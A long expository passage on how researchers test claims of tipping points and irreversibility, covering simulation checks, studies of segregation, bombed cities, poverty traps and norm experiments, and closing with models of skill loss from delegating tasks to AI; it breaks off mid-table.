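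The threshold can also change with population size. When Toral and Tessone put the same simulated people on a grid and let them talk only to neighbours, the initial share of support needed fell roughly as N^−0.48, where N is the number of people. A population 100 times larger therefore needs about a ninth of the share, and in an infinite population any support is enough. They argue that it would be misleading to conclude that there is no transition, since real societies are finite. They are right, but a threshold from such a model means little unless the researcher also reports the population size.

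In a model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, people copy cultural traits from neighbours who already resemble them. If people also change traits at random, a single shared culture gives way to many once the rate of random change passes a critical value. On a grid, that value falls 200-fold as the population grows from 100 to 10,000.

Lengthening the runs is itself a test, because the time a model takes to settle depends on how many stable states it has. Ding, Lubetzky and Peres (2008), in *The mixing time evolution of Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*, derived how this time grows with N for a model of a magnet whose equations match the feedback model with h = 0. It grows only with the logarithm of N if b is below 1, with √N if b = 1, and exponentially if b is above 1. If doubling the population barely changes the settling time, a second stable state is unlikely.

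The remaining tests change details that a modeller may have chosen for convenience. One such detail is the order in which people update their choices. Two friends who want to match but start with different choices will swap forever if they update simultaneously, but will agree after one move if they take turns. In 1993 Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance reran a simulation by Martin Nowak and Robert May in which cooperation had survived among neighbours on a grid. When the players updated one at a time instead of all together, everyone ended up defecting.

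The transition can also depend on the network. Toral and Tessone report that Axelrod's model, without random changes, still has a transition on a network with a few long-distance links, though at a different parameter value. On one common type of network with highly connected hubs, the threshold depends on population size and there is no transition in the limit of infinite population. If a result changes like this, the claim should be limited to societies with that network or timing, and the modeller needs evidence that the real society is one of them.

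### Crossing a boundary by chance

The group of ten in the investment game eventually tipped because of rare mistakes, although no parameter changed. Such a crossing of a basin boundary by chance is noise-induced tipping. In Holehouse and Pollitt's model, the long-run probability that exactly n of the N people choose A is proportional to

C(N, n) × exp[N(hm + bm²/2)], with m = 2n/N − 1

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to pick n people out of N. With 50 people, b = 1.5 and h = 0.025, the group spends about 89% of its time in the upper state and most of the rest in the lower one.

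A single run takes a long time to show this pattern. Holehouse and Pollitt calculated that the influence of the starting state takes about 1,289 time units to fade, or about 25 years if people reconsider weekly. The table uses their model to estimate how long the group takes, on average, to move to the other state.

| Number of people | Wait in the lower state | Wait in the upper state |
|---|---|---|
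| 50 | 28 years | 220 years |
| 100 | 3,000 years | 200,000 years |
| 200 | 37 million years | 190 billion years |

The waits grow exponentially with N because random fluctuations in the share choosing A shrink as 1/√N, as *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (2012) notes, while the distance to the boundary stays the same. Each additional person reduces the chance of a fluctuation large enough to reach the boundary by a constant factor. Adding ten people multiplies the wait to leave the lower state by about 2.6.

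A simulation with a few dozen agents can therefore show frequent switching that a town would never experience. If such a model is the only evidence that a society will drift out of a bad state by itself, the drift may be due to the small number of agents. But the calculation assumes that people's whims are independent. News that reaches everyone at once doesn't average out in a large population, so a real society could switch much sooner than the table suggests.

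The form of the noise also matters. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) compares equally likely mistakes with the rule in Brock and Durlauf's model, under which mistakes that lose more payoff are less likely. Suppose matching others gives a payoff of 2 on one option and 1 on the other, and a mismatch gives 0. The exponent in the waiting time is then twice as large for the better option as for the worse one if mistakes are equally likely, and four times as large under the other rule.

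Holehouse and Pollitt also found that a bad state can last longer when people care about everyone's total payoff instead of just their own. The effective pressure to conform doubles, because each person also counts the benefit that their conformity brings to others. The group agrees more strongly, but it is also more likely to get stuck on the worse option.

A group's response to a repeated outside push depends on its size, because waiting times do. Toral and Tessone describe a model in which advertising favours each of two opinions in turn. A group of 100 follows the advertising well, but a group of 10 switches too erratically to follow it and a group of 1,000 switches too rarely.

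Researchers can also judge how secure a state is by its distance from its basin boundary. Lundström (2018), in *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures*, proposes several measures that they can estimate by disturbing a model many times. These include the share of disturbances after which the model returns to the state, the smallest disturbance after which it doesn't, and the time it takes to return.

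The first two measures can disagree. A ball on a wide stand may sit close to one edge, so most pushes are harmless but a small one in the wrong direction knocks it off. The share of safe disturbances also depends on which disturbances the researcher tries, so they should resemble shocks the real system could face.

In the feedback model, a group must shift by 40 percentage points to leave the lower state and by 46 to leave the upper one. A group of 50 stays in the upper state eight times as long as in the lower one, because waiting time depends on both the distance and how strongly people are pulled back along the way.

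### Changing conditions too quickly

All the tests so far hold the parameter still or move it slowly. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, showed that a parameter can also tip a system by moving too fast, without passing any bifurcation. They call this rate-dependent tipping, though rate-induced tipping is now the more common name. Their example is

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

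For any fixed value of the parameter λ, there is a stable equilibrium at x = −λ − √μ and an unstable one 2√μ above it. Raising λ shifts both by the same amount, so they never meet.

Now let μ = 1 and let λ rise by r per unit of time. If g is the distance of the state above the moving stable equilibrium, then

dg/dt = r − g(2 − g)

The state catches up at a speed of g(2 − g), which is at most 1, at g = 1. If r = 0.75, the state follows the equilibrium at a constant distance of 0.5. If r is above 1, the state can't keep up. Once g passes 2, the state has crossed the basin boundary and will keep moving away from the equilibrium even if λ stops changing.

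Whether the state crosses the boundary depends on both the speed and the size of the change. At r = 2, it crosses after λ has risen by about 3.1. At r = 1.1, it crosses after a rise of about 8.8, and below r = 1 it never does. Raising λ by 5 therefore causes tipping at r = 2 but not at r = 1.1. Similarly, a town might adapt to losing a thousand jobs over twenty years but not over two.

Recovery from small disturbances gives a poor estimate of the critical rate. Near the equilibrium, a state at distance g recovers at a speed of about 2g. If that held all the way to the boundary, the critical rate would be 4. The true rate is 1, because the pull toward equilibrium weakens further out.

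A simulation run only at fixed parameter values can't reveal rate-induced tipping, however many values the researcher tries. Researchers can test for it by making the same change at several speeds. Ashwin and colleagues give an example in which a system with only one stable state fails to keep up with a fast change, so finding only one stable state doesn't rule out rate-induced tipping.

### Finding the states that simulations avoid

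Ordinary runs move away from an unstable equilibrium, so they never show the basin boundary directly. Equation-free methods locate it by using the simulation in place of an explicit equation for how the population average changes. Avitabile and colleagues describe the procedure: the researcher creates a population with a chosen average, runs it briefly, and measures the new average. An equilibrium, stable or unstable, is a value that the brief run leaves unchanged on average.

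In the feedback model with b = 1.5 and h = 0.025, groups that start with 45% choosing A fall to about 43.4% after a week, on average, while groups that start at 50% rise to about 51.6%. Linear interpolation between the two changes puts the basin boundary, where the average change is zero, at 47.5%.

Noise is the main difficulty. In a group of 1,000, chance moves a single run by about 3 percentage points in a week, roughly twice the drift, so the researcher must average over many runs. Avitabile and colleagues developed a way to remove much of the noise from this calculation. Many populations also have the same average, so the artificial starting population may be arranged unrealistically. If it is, the simulation needs a little time to correct the arrangement before measurement begins, a step that *Data-driven Control of Agent-based Models* (2022) calls healing.

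Numerical continuation follows an equilibrium as a parameter changes, using each solution as the first guess for the next. Increasing the parameter step by step fails at a fold, because there is no nearby equilibrium beyond it. The usual remedy, pseudo-arclength continuation, steps along the curve of equilibria and solves for the parameter and the state together.

In the feedback model with b = 1.5, the curve follows the lower state up to the fold at h ≈ 0.21, where 21% choose A. It then turns back along the unstable equilibrium to h ≈ −0.21, where 79% choose A, and turns again onto the upper state. Finding this middle branch is much stronger evidence of a tipping point than a steep change in the average, because it shows where the boundary between the two states lies and where it disappears.

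*Control-based continuation* (2015) extends the idea to physical experiments, which may have no model. A controller holds the system near a target state, and the researcher adjusts the target until the controller no longer has to intervene. The system would then stay there without control, though any disturbance might dislodge it. *Continuation with Non-invasive Control Schemes* (2022) uses this approach to find unstable states in a pedestrian evacuation scenario.

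Another approach uses machine learning to fit simple equations to the simulation's output and analyses those equations instead. *Tasks Makyth Models* (2023) warns that this is difficult near tipping points, where solutions of the fitted equations can go to infinity in a finite time.

### Mapping the phases of a simulated economy

Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues (2013), in *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models*, applied several of these tests to a simulated economy. They argued that before fitting such a model to data, researchers should map its phases, the regions of parameter values where its behavior is qualitatively the same. They began with an existing model, Mark I, in which firms adjust prices and output by rules of thumb and borrow to pay wages. Unemployment stayed low until the baseline interest rate reached about 2.1%. Above that, production collapsed and almost everyone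 lost their job.

Between 2.1% and 3.1%, average unemployment took intermediate values, as if the economy worsened gradually. Gualdi and colleagues found that these values appeared only because the simulations settled slowly near the threshold, even though they had discarded the first 50,000 time steps. In the original rules, firms took only 80% of the loan they needed once its interest rate passed 5%. The collapse remained when Gualdi and colleagues replaced this hard cut-off with a gradual fall in borrowing between 5% and 10%.

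To find the cause, they built a simpler version, Mark 0, which treats households as a single group. What mattered most was R, the speed at which firms hire when demand exceeds output divided by the speed at which they fire when it falls short. For slow hiring and firing, they calculated the critical value as

R_c ≈ 1 − γ(2 + β)² / [2(1 + β)]

where γ is the largest fraction by which a firm changes its price in one step and β is how strongly customers prefer cheaper firms. With γ = 0.1 and β = 2, the economy collapses if firms hire at less than about 73% of the speed at which they fire.

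If prices never fluctuate, every level of employment is an equilibrium, just as every riot size was in the riot model at α = 1. Fluctuating prices make output drift up if R is above R_c and down if it is below. In this simplified analysis, only one outcome is stable on each side of R_c, so the jump is more like the riot model's reversible jump than a fold. An abrupt collapse in Mark 0 is therefore not evidence of hysteresis. Sweeping R down and back up would test for hysteresis.

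The transition barely depended on the number of firms, and even a single firm produced something similar. It also remained when Gualdi and colleagues let firms adjust wages, which added inflation and deflation to the model. But when they made hiring and firing depend on each firm's financial health, unemployment rose continuously instead of jumping. The claim that slow hiring and fast firing can cause high unemployment in this model is thus more robust than the claim that the change is sudden.

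Limiting how much debt firms could carry revealed another phase, in which unemployment was usually near zero but spiked at fairly regular intervals. Firms' debts built up together until some firms went bankrupt. Households bore the losses and cut their spending, so more firms failed. This phase was more fragile, and disappeared if households bore the cost of no more than about 81% of bankruptcies, with healthy firms rescuing the rest, or if firms paid out at least a quarter of their profits and cash reserves.

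Even a stable version of the simulated economy took about 200 steps to settle, or 50 years if a step is three months. Gualdi and colleagues doubted that firms' habits would stay fixed for that long, and concluded that the long-run state of such a model may be irrelevant to a real economy. They still valued these models for revealing scenarios that people would not otherwise have imagined.

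## Testing for thresholds and basin boundaries in real societies

Researchers can start a simulation from both extremes, sweep a parameter up and back, and rerun it until chance averages out. A real society has only one history, so empirical researchers look for situations that partly substitute for these experiments, such as thousands of neighbourhoods with different starting points, or a war that destroyed some cities and spared others.

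### Neighbourhoods that change quickly

In 1971 Thomas Schelling described how American neighbourhoods could become almost completely segregated even if few white residents wanted that. Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, writes Schelling's model in the same form as the riot model. F(w) is the share of white people willing to live in a neighbourhood where a share w of residents is white. If white buyers have first refusal on every home and nonwhite families take the rest, the equilibria are the points where F(w) = w.

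Suppose the minimum white share that white people accept in their neighbourhood follows a normal distribution with a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The basin boundary is then at 86% white. A neighbourhood above it ends up about 99% white, and one below it ends up with no white residents, although the typical white person would accept a neighbourhood that is a quarter nonwhite. This result depends on white people having fairly similar preferences. If a third want at least 30% white neighbours, a third at least 60% and a third at least 90%, there are four stable mixtures, and crossing a boundary only moves the neighbourhood to the next one.

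Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, looked for tipping points in US census data from 1970 to 2000. In their model, the tipping point is a fold. As minority families' demand for homes rises, the minority share of a mixed neighbourhood grows gradually until the stable equilibrium meets an unstable one and both disappear, leaving only the all-minority equilibrium. A later fall in minority demand will typically not bring the mixed neighbourhood back.

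If this is right, neighbourhoods just past the threshold should lose white residents much faster than those just short of it. Card and colleagues compared census tracts, which have about 4,000 people each. Searching for the biggest jump and measuring it in the same data would turn up jumps even where none exist, so they used a random two thirds of each city's tracts to locate its threshold and measured the jump in the remaining third. The table gives the jump as a percentage of a tract's population at the start of the decade.

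| Decade | Metropolitan areas | Average threshold (minority share) | Drop in white population growth past the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 104 | 11.9% | 12 points |
| 1980s | 113 | 13.5% | 14 points |
| 1990s | 114 | 14.5% | 7 points |

Thresholds were higher in cities where white residents had more tolerant racial attitudes, as the model implies. But in Pittsburgh in the 1980s, white population growth varied smoothly with the minority share.

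Card and colleagues also count a steep slope near the threshold as tipping, because neighbourhoods within a city may have different thresholds and census boundaries may not match real ones. That is reasonable, but it means their test can't distinguish a fold from a change that is merely steep. The test also measures only how fast a neighbourhood leaves its old state. Easterly points out that such local instability is necessary but not sufficient for Schelling's story, which is also about where neighbourhoods end up.

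Easterly used the same census data to fit a single smooth curve for the change in a tract's white share over all 30 years. Schelling's model requires the curve to cross zero, with the whitest neighbourhoods staying white or becoming whiter, but Easterly found no such crossing. When he let the curve shift up or down for each of 202 metropolitan areas, only Johnson City, Tennessee, had a tipping point.

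The two studies conflict less than they seem to. By Easterly's estimates, a neighbourhood that was 85% white in 1970 lost about 28 percentage points of its white share by 2000, while an all-white one lost 16 and a half-white one lost 13. The average loss was about 18. All-white neighbourhoods therefore lost slightly less than average and 85%-white ones lost much more, which is roughly the pattern that Card and colleagues treat as tipping, because they compare each tract with its city's average. Subtracting the average makes sense for studying who moves where, since the nonwhite population of these areas nearly tripled while the white population grew by 15%. But Schelling's upper stable state requires some neighbourhoods to stay white in absolute terms, and Easterly's result is evidence against that.

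*Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change* (Davis, Easton and Thies, 2025) challenges the jump that Card and colleagues found in 1970s Chicago, a drop of about 30 points at a threshold minority share of 5.7%. Below the threshold, the white population had almost vanished in some tracts and had grown in others by three times the tract's original population. The growing tracts were mostly thinly populated suburbs, so part of the jump came from comparing new suburbs that white families were moving into with old city neighbourhoods that they were leaving.

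Davis and colleagues then divided the tracts of more than 100 metropolitan areas into three groups. In suburbs, the jump was large in the 1970s and 1980s, but it came from white people moving in, away from existing minority areas. City tracts far from those areas, which should be the cleanest test of a neighbourhood tipping by itself, showed no measurable jump in the first two decades and a small one in the third. In city tracts near existing minority areas, the jump averaged only about 5%, although most of the drastic change happened there. In the 1970s, these tracts were over six times as likely as suburban ones to lose 25 points or more.

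Feedback between neighbours may still be strong. Davis and colleagues favour another of Schelling's models, in which people also care about who lives in nearby areas, so change spreads along the edges of existing clusters. That model also has multiple equilibria if racial preferences are strong enough. They acknowledge that their evidence is not causal, though they doubt that sorting by income could explain the clusters. Their results undermine the idea that one critical percentage applies across a city.

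Another approach is to estimate people's preferences and compute the equilibria from them. Caetano and Maheshri (2017), in *School segregation and the identification of tipping behavior*, did this for Los Angeles schools from 1995 to 2012. They estimated how parents respond to the racial mix of a school, then simulated what would happen from other starting mixes. An earlier draft reported that over 60% of schools had a tipping point. The 2017 version found that schools varied a great deal in whether they had tipping points and where those points were, and that many schools were still out of equilibrium in 2012. This method can find a boundary that no school has crossed, which a search for jumps can't. But the boundary may lie at a racial mix that few parents have ever faced, so it is only as reliable as the estimated preferences.

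### Cities after a disaster

A large shock is a more direct test for a second stable state. Suppose a city has stable populations of 100,000 and 300,000, with a boundary at 180,000. If bombing cuts the population from 300,000 to 200,000, the city should grow back. If bombing cuts it to 150,000, the city should keep shrinking after the war, even though nothing about its location has changed.

Davis and Weinstein (2002) found in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* that the populations of Japanese cities bombed by the Allies in the Second World War returned to their pre-war trends within about two decades. In *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2008), they extended the test to eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities and found no support for multiple equilibria. They concluded that natural advantages such as location determine the overall pattern of where people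 live, while the benefits of crowding together influence how uneven that pattern is.

According to the Broadstreet blog article *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, Steven Brakman, Harry Garretsen and Marc Schramm found in 2004 that West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones had, but East German cities did not. East Germany also had a new economic system after the war, so its cities may have diverged because their circumstances had changed, without crossing a basin boundary.

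Recovery is evidence against multiple equilibria because a city with a single equilibrium would recover, whereas with several equilibria, some of the many bombed cities might have settled at a different size. But recovery only limits where a boundary could be. If a city recovers after losing half its people, any boundary lies below half its old size. In the example above, the city that falls to 200,000 recovers even though a second stable state exists.

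The atomic bomb destroyed the centre of Hiroshima but not the outskirts, yet Takeda and Yamagishi, in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, found from block-level records that the city regained its earlier structure within five years. They fitted a model in which people and firms benefit from being near each other and choose locations partly by what they expect others to do. The model reproduces the recovery, but it also has an equilibrium in which the centre never recovers. Takeda and Yamagishi suggest that people may have returned because they expected others to return. If so, the same ruined city could have recovered or not, and measuring the damage would not reveal a boundary between the two outcomes. But the outcome without recovery appears only in the fitted model, so this conclusion depends on how well the model describes the benefits of proximity.

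Some cities have lost their natural advantages without being destroyed. Many North American towns grew up where rapids or falls forced traders to unload their boats and carry the goods overland, which is called portage. *Portage and Path Dependence* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012) studies such sites in the South, the Mid-Atlantic and the Midwest, including the line of falls on rivers flowing to the Atlantic. Portage and water power lost their importance long ago, but the sites still influence where people live.

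The portage cities are close to a test of hysteresis, since the original cause came and went and the effect remained. The study's main weakness is that a site might have kept some other advantage. Bleakley and Lin also had to consider whether people stayed because old buildings and roads were still useful. If so, a city would be declining very slowly towards its old size rather than being in a second stable state. They interpret the evidence as path dependence, meaning that a city's history helps determine its present size.

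The Japanese and American findings are compatible. A city's basin may be wide enough that the city stays in it after being bombed and after the reason for its founding is gone. Lin and Rauch (2020) take a similar view of the wider literature in *What Future for History Dependence in Spatial Economics?*, writing that history sometimes matters for the size of cities and that geography may not completely determine where people live.

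### One cow and a threshold

A researcher can plot the whole transition curve by measuring where many people start and where they end up. If the curve of later wealth against earlier wealth is S-shaped and crosses the 45-degree line from below, the crossing is a basin boundary, like the 14-rioter point in Granovetter's crowd. Economists call the lower basin a poverty trap.

Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do People Stay Poor?*, found such a curve in rural Bangladesh. In a programme for about 6,000 very poor households, the Bangladeshi charity BRAC offered women in half of them a one-off transfer, as MIT News reported. This was typically a cow worth about $490, along with training and some support for living costs. After four years, households that had started above $504 in assets, counting the cow, had usually gained more, and those that had started below had usually lost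 some. The two stable levels were about $410 and $800. Over 11 years, households above the threshold also moved from casual labour into running small livestock businesses.

In April 2026 Karlan, Raswan and Udry challenged this result in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*. They estimated similar curves for seven other programmes, in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan, Peru and Bangladesh, and none had the S-shape. The World Bank economist David McKenzie explains their two objections to the original curve in *The dangers of taking theory too literally* (2026).

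One problem is how to treat households with no assets. At the four-year mark, 8.4% of households reported none, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Balboni and colleagues therefore divided assets by 1,000 taka, the Bangladeshi currency, and added 1 before taking logarithms. The choice of unit can determine whether a group appears to be growing. Suppose 100 households each start with 30,000 taka, 92 of them double their assets and 8 lose everything. With assets in thousands of taka, the average logarithm rises by 0.35. With assets in single taka, it falls by 0.19, because a drop to zero counts for three times as much. Karlan and colleagues tried four alternatives, and the S-shaped crossing appeared in at most one of them. When they used plain taka without logarithms, households at every starting level were much better off on average after four years.

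Their other objection is that a household could be above the threshold simply because cows were expensive where it lived. Almost every woman in the programme received one cow, which the study valued at the price in her village, and the threshold was only about $14 above the average value of a cow. Places with expensive cows also had less river erosion, better access to electricity and more educated households, and assets grew faster there even among poor households that received nothing. BRAC chose at random who got the offer, but which households started above the $504 threshold was not random.

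In a May 2026 reply, Balboni and colleagues rightly stress that differences between households make traps hard to identify. Suppose every household is in a trap and ends at either $410 or $800, but their thresholds are spread evenly between those two values. Of the households that start at $605, half have a threshold below that and rise to $800, while the other half fall to $410, so their average stays at $605. The average also stays unchanged at every other starting level between $410 and $800, so the average curve lies on the 45-degree line and shows no trap.

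Karlan and colleagues agree that poverty trap theory is surely true for some households but doubt that anyone can show it for a broad population. They also found no divergence from any threshold in long-term surveys of rural households in Bangladesh and Ghana. Kraay and McKenzie (2014) concluded in *Do Poverty Traps Exist?* that the stagnant incomes predicted by standard models are quite rare. McKenzie thinks the best candidates are remote herding communities in Ethiopia and Kenya, where cattle are the only way to make a living and nobody can borrow. Elsewhere, people can earn money in many ways that need different amounts of capital, so they can move up in small steps instead of the single large one the theory assumes.

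After these exchanges, the Bangladesh programme is still good evidence that a large transfer helps very poor families, but it is weak evidence for a boundary at any particular sum, and even weaker evidence that a slightly smaller transfer would have been wasted.

### Tipping groups on purpose

Laboratory experiments avoid most of these problems, because the researcher sets the starting state and knows what caused the change. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited people online and paid them for agreeing on a name. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who always pushed for a different one. The experiment had 10 groups of 20 participants, according to the Annenberg School for Communication, where Centola works. Confederates who made up less than 25% of a group failed to change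 its convention, and at 25% the change was abrupt.

Centola and colleagues expected the critical share to vary with the setting, although people often quote 25% as a general law. In a simple model, each ordinary member uses whichever name they heard most often in their last few encounters. If they remember three encounters, this is Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, and the committed minority needs to exceed about 11%. The threshold rises to about 17% if they remember five encounters and about 24% if they remember 11, and it approaches half with a very long memory. So 25% is a plausible figure for people who play many quick rounds of a naming game, but a population whose habits draw on more past encounters would probably need a larger minority.

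The experiment also can't locate the threshold very precisely. In a group of 20, adding one confederate changes the committed share by nearly 5 points, so ten groups are too few to tell a threshold of 22% from one of 25%.

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021), the pressure for change came from the participants, whose preferences shifted gradually away from the established norm. Anyone who deviated from the norm faced a penalty. In 96% of the experimental societies, a threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change. When participants set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and norms that harmed them persisted. Participants who started a change tended to be more willing to take risks and to dislike conformity more.

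To see why the cost matters, suppose people gain an amount a by using the option they prefer and lose an amount c whenever a randomly chosen partner uses the other one. Someone who prefers the new option should switch when the share of people using it exceeds

½(1 − a/c)

The threshold is 25% if the penalty is twice the gain and 37.5% if it is four times the gain. A threshold measured under one penalty therefore can't be applied to a society with a different penalty, but the formula still can, provided a and c can be measured.

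These experiments are the best demonstrations that groups can tip, and they strongly support threshold models in general. They give much weaker support for any specific threshold percentage in a large population, where people meet in networks, have more than two options and keep their habits for years. A group that switches while the confederates are still pushing shows only that the old convention is no longer stable. To find out whether the change lasts, the researchers would have to withdraw the confederates and keep observing the group.

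### Warnings before a jump

A society approaching a fold may show signs of it beforehand. The slope of f at the stable equilibrium approaches zero, so the society recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, which ecologists call critical slowing down. If k is the rate of recovery and random shocks keep arriving at the same strength, the variance of the fluctuations is proportional to 1/k, and the correlation between values one time unit apart is e^(−k).

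For the normal form dx/dt = m − x², the recovery rate is k = 2√m. As m falls from 0.25 to 0.01, k falls from 1 to 0.2, the variance rises fivefold, and the correlation between observations one time unit apart rises from 0.37 to 0.82. In principle, someone who doesn't know the mechanism could track the variance and correlation and warn that a tipping point is near.

An early-warning method can miss a real transition because its signal is subtle, or it can give a false alarm. Researchers have seldom measured how often each error happens, a criticism Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings made in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012). If tipping is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct warnings. Suppose 5 of 100 societies are approaching a fold, and a warning sign appears in 80% of those and 20% of the others. The sign then appears in 4 societies that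 are about to tip and 19 that are not, so more than four in five warnings are false.

A society's recovery from disturbances can also slow down without a tipping point nearby. Brock and Durlauf's model has no tipping point when b = 0.9, yet as h rises and the share choosing A goes from 10% to 50%, the recovery rate falls from about 0.68 to 0.10 per unit of time. This looks like a clear warning of a jump, but none occurs, and recovery speeds up again once the share passes 50%. Sonia Kéfi and colleagues made the general point in the title of a 2012 paper, *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*. Charles Perretti and Stephan Munch reported the same year that such indicators fail at noise levels common in ecological systems.

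Researchers have often tested the indicators on records of known past transitions, but some of those transitions may have been chance crossings of a basin boundary under constant conditions. A record chosen because it ends in a crossing will tend to include the unusual run of shocks that caused it, and this run can look like rising variance and slower recovery. Boettiger (2012) links this problem to the "prosecutor's fallacy". In a trial, the fallacy is to conclude that a defendant is probably guilty because the evidence would be unlikely if they were innocent. Here, it is to assume that a pattern found before known collapses must be a sign of approaching collapse.

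When chance causes the jump, there may be no warning, as Boettiger and Hastings argued in a 2013 follow-up paper, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*. In the feedback model, for example, a group of 50 people eventually leaves the lower state by chance. The pressure to conform and the private advantage of A stay constant, so the recovery rate is the same on the day before the jump as it was years earlier.

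Most social datasets have too few observations to show a warning in any case. Showing that variance and correlation are both rising requires at least dozens of observations, and the neighbourhood researchers had four census observations of each tract over 30 years.

### What a claim of irreversibility needs

None of these tests shows that a change is permanent, and most of them can't, because the suspected cause moved in only one direction. In the census studies, for example, the minority population of most American cities rose in all three decades, so the data can't show whether neighbourhoods past the threshold would have changed back if minority demand had fallen. Andreoni and colleagues similarly note in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* that field data alone make it difficult to know whether a norm reflects current attitudes or has outlasted them.

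The most important requirement is an episode in which the cause went away. Portage sites meet it because boats stopped needing them. A policy that a government introduced and later repealed would also work, as would an experiment that withdraws what it introduced. Experiments on AI use and skill, for example, need to measure what people can do after the tool is gone. An effect that remains when the cause returns to its old level is evidence of hysteresis. Strict irreversibility becomes plausible only if the effect also remains when researchers push the cause well past its old level.

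The follow-up must be much longer than the time a reversible system takes to recover. Japanese cities took about 20 years to recover, so a study that ended after five could have mistaken their losses for permanent ones. If an effect halves every 20 years, 68% of it remains after 11 years, the length of the Bangladesh survey. Three or more measurements after the cause has gone are much better than one, because they can show whether the effect is fading.

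Researchers also need comparable people or places that never experienced the change. Otherwise, they can't tell a society stuck in a second state from one whose circumstances are different, which is the problem with East German cities and expensive cows. They need individual records too, because averages can hide traps when thresholds differ, as in the example where every household was trapped but the average didn't change.

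Finally, a claim of irreversibility has to specify which ways of reversing the change it rules out. Even if no affordable gift of livestock could lift a household in rural Bangladesh past its threshold, moving to a city might. In India, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found in 2021 that households in a similar programme kept their gains partly by taking better-paid work, often by migrating. A study that tested only larger herds would have missed this way out of poverty.

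## Models of skill and delegation to AI

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even if AI improves only gradually and no AI ever tries to seize power, people could suffer an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state. In their view, these three systems serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, people lose the leverage they would use to correct course. Losses in one area also spread to others, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money to shape laws and public opinion. *Position*, a conference version of the paper, calls the resulting disempowerment global and permanent.

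*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, has no equation for the loss of human influence and no critical level of automation. Its one simplified model is about wages, which grow at first and then collapse as the share of tasks that only humans can do falls to zero. That share falls on a fixed schedule, so the model has no tipping point. Kulveit and colleagues list the key thresholds or tipping points for human influence among the open questions, and they think it is currently possible to intervene. They therefore claim that an irreversible state may lie ahead, because people would need the influence they had lost in order to recover it. This feedback would create a second stable state only if it were strong enough.

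One of the feedbacks they describe is simple enough to write as equations. When people expect AI to do a task, they have less reason to develop the skill themselves, and their lack of skill then makes AI more attractive. Two papers from 2026 model a version of this loop in which people lose skill by delegating.

### Delegating what AI does better

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, consider a learner who faces many similar tasks, such as homework problems, and hands some of them to AI. Let s be the learner's skill and a the AI's skill, both between 0 and 1, and let p be the share of tasks the learner delegates. The expected error is (1 − s)² on a task the learner does and (1 − a)² on a task the AI does. Then

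ds/dt = s(1 − s)[(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, the term (1 − p)(1 − s) represents learning from practice, which slows as less remains to learn. The term Δps represents the decay of unused skill, with strength Δ. In the second equation, the learner delegates more if the AI makes smaller errors and less if it makes larger ones, and κ sets how quickly. The factors s(1 − s) and p(1 − p) keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1. Huang and Vishnoi chose them for that purpose and don't claim that people learn in exactly this way.

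The main example has a = 0.5, κ = 3 and Δ = 2. The unit of time is arbitrary. A learner who practises without AI takes about 6.5 units to get from 20% to 80% skill, so if that takes a year, one unit is about eight weeks.

If p is fixed, for instance because a teacher decides which tasks students may delegate, there is one stable level of skill:

s = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

A learner who always delegates 10% of tasks ends up with 82% skill, and one who always delegates half ends up with 33%. Delegation lowers skill in this model, but learners who delegate the same share of tasks reach the same level regardless of their history.

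If the learner adjusts p, there are two stable states. In one, the learner has full skill and delegates nothing. In the other, the learner has no skill and delegates everything. Between them is a saddle, where the learner is exactly as skilled as the AI, so s = a, and delegates a share (1 − a)/(1 − a + Δa), which is one third in the main example. The starting points that lead to the saddle form a curve, and this curve is the basin boundary. Huang and Vishnoi proved that there is a single such curve, that it never slopes downward, and that it runs from the corner with no skill and no delegation to the corner with full skill and full delegation. Solving the equations numerically for the main example gives these points on it:

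| Learner's skill at the start | Share delegated above which all skill is eventually lost |
|---|---|
| 20% | 7% |
| 40% | 24% |
| 60% | 43% |
| 80% | 62% |

Beginners are therefore the most vulnerable. Someone with 20% skill who delegates one task in ten loses that skill completely, while someone with 80% skill who delegates half of all tasks eventually masters the subject.

Better AI lowers the boundary. Huang and Vishnoi proved that the boundary never rises as the AI's skill, a, increases, and that for any starting point, some value of a puts the boundary exactly there. A learner with 80% skill is on the boundary when delegating 62% of tasks if a is 0.5, but only 11% if a is 0.8. Both stable states exist for every a below 1, so no bifurcation happens between these values. A better AI tips some learners because the boundary has moved past them.

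The harm is also hard to see at first. If a learner starts out worse than the AI, delegating lowers the error rate immediately, but a learner who never used AI eventually does better. Huang and Vishnoi proved that the advantage of delegating ends no later than when the learner without AI becomes as good as the AI. If time is scaled so that going from 20% to 80% skill takes a year, a learner starting at 40% reaches that point after about six weeks if a = 0.5 and about 20 months if a = 0.9.

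### Which variants keep the two outcomes

Huang and Vishnoi changed the model in eight ways and found two basins each time. They make clear that their theorems cover only the main version and that the evidence for the variants differs in strength.

| Change to the model | Evidence for two basins |
|---|---|
| The AI is better at some tasks than others | Exact, since the equations keep their form with an effective AI skill |
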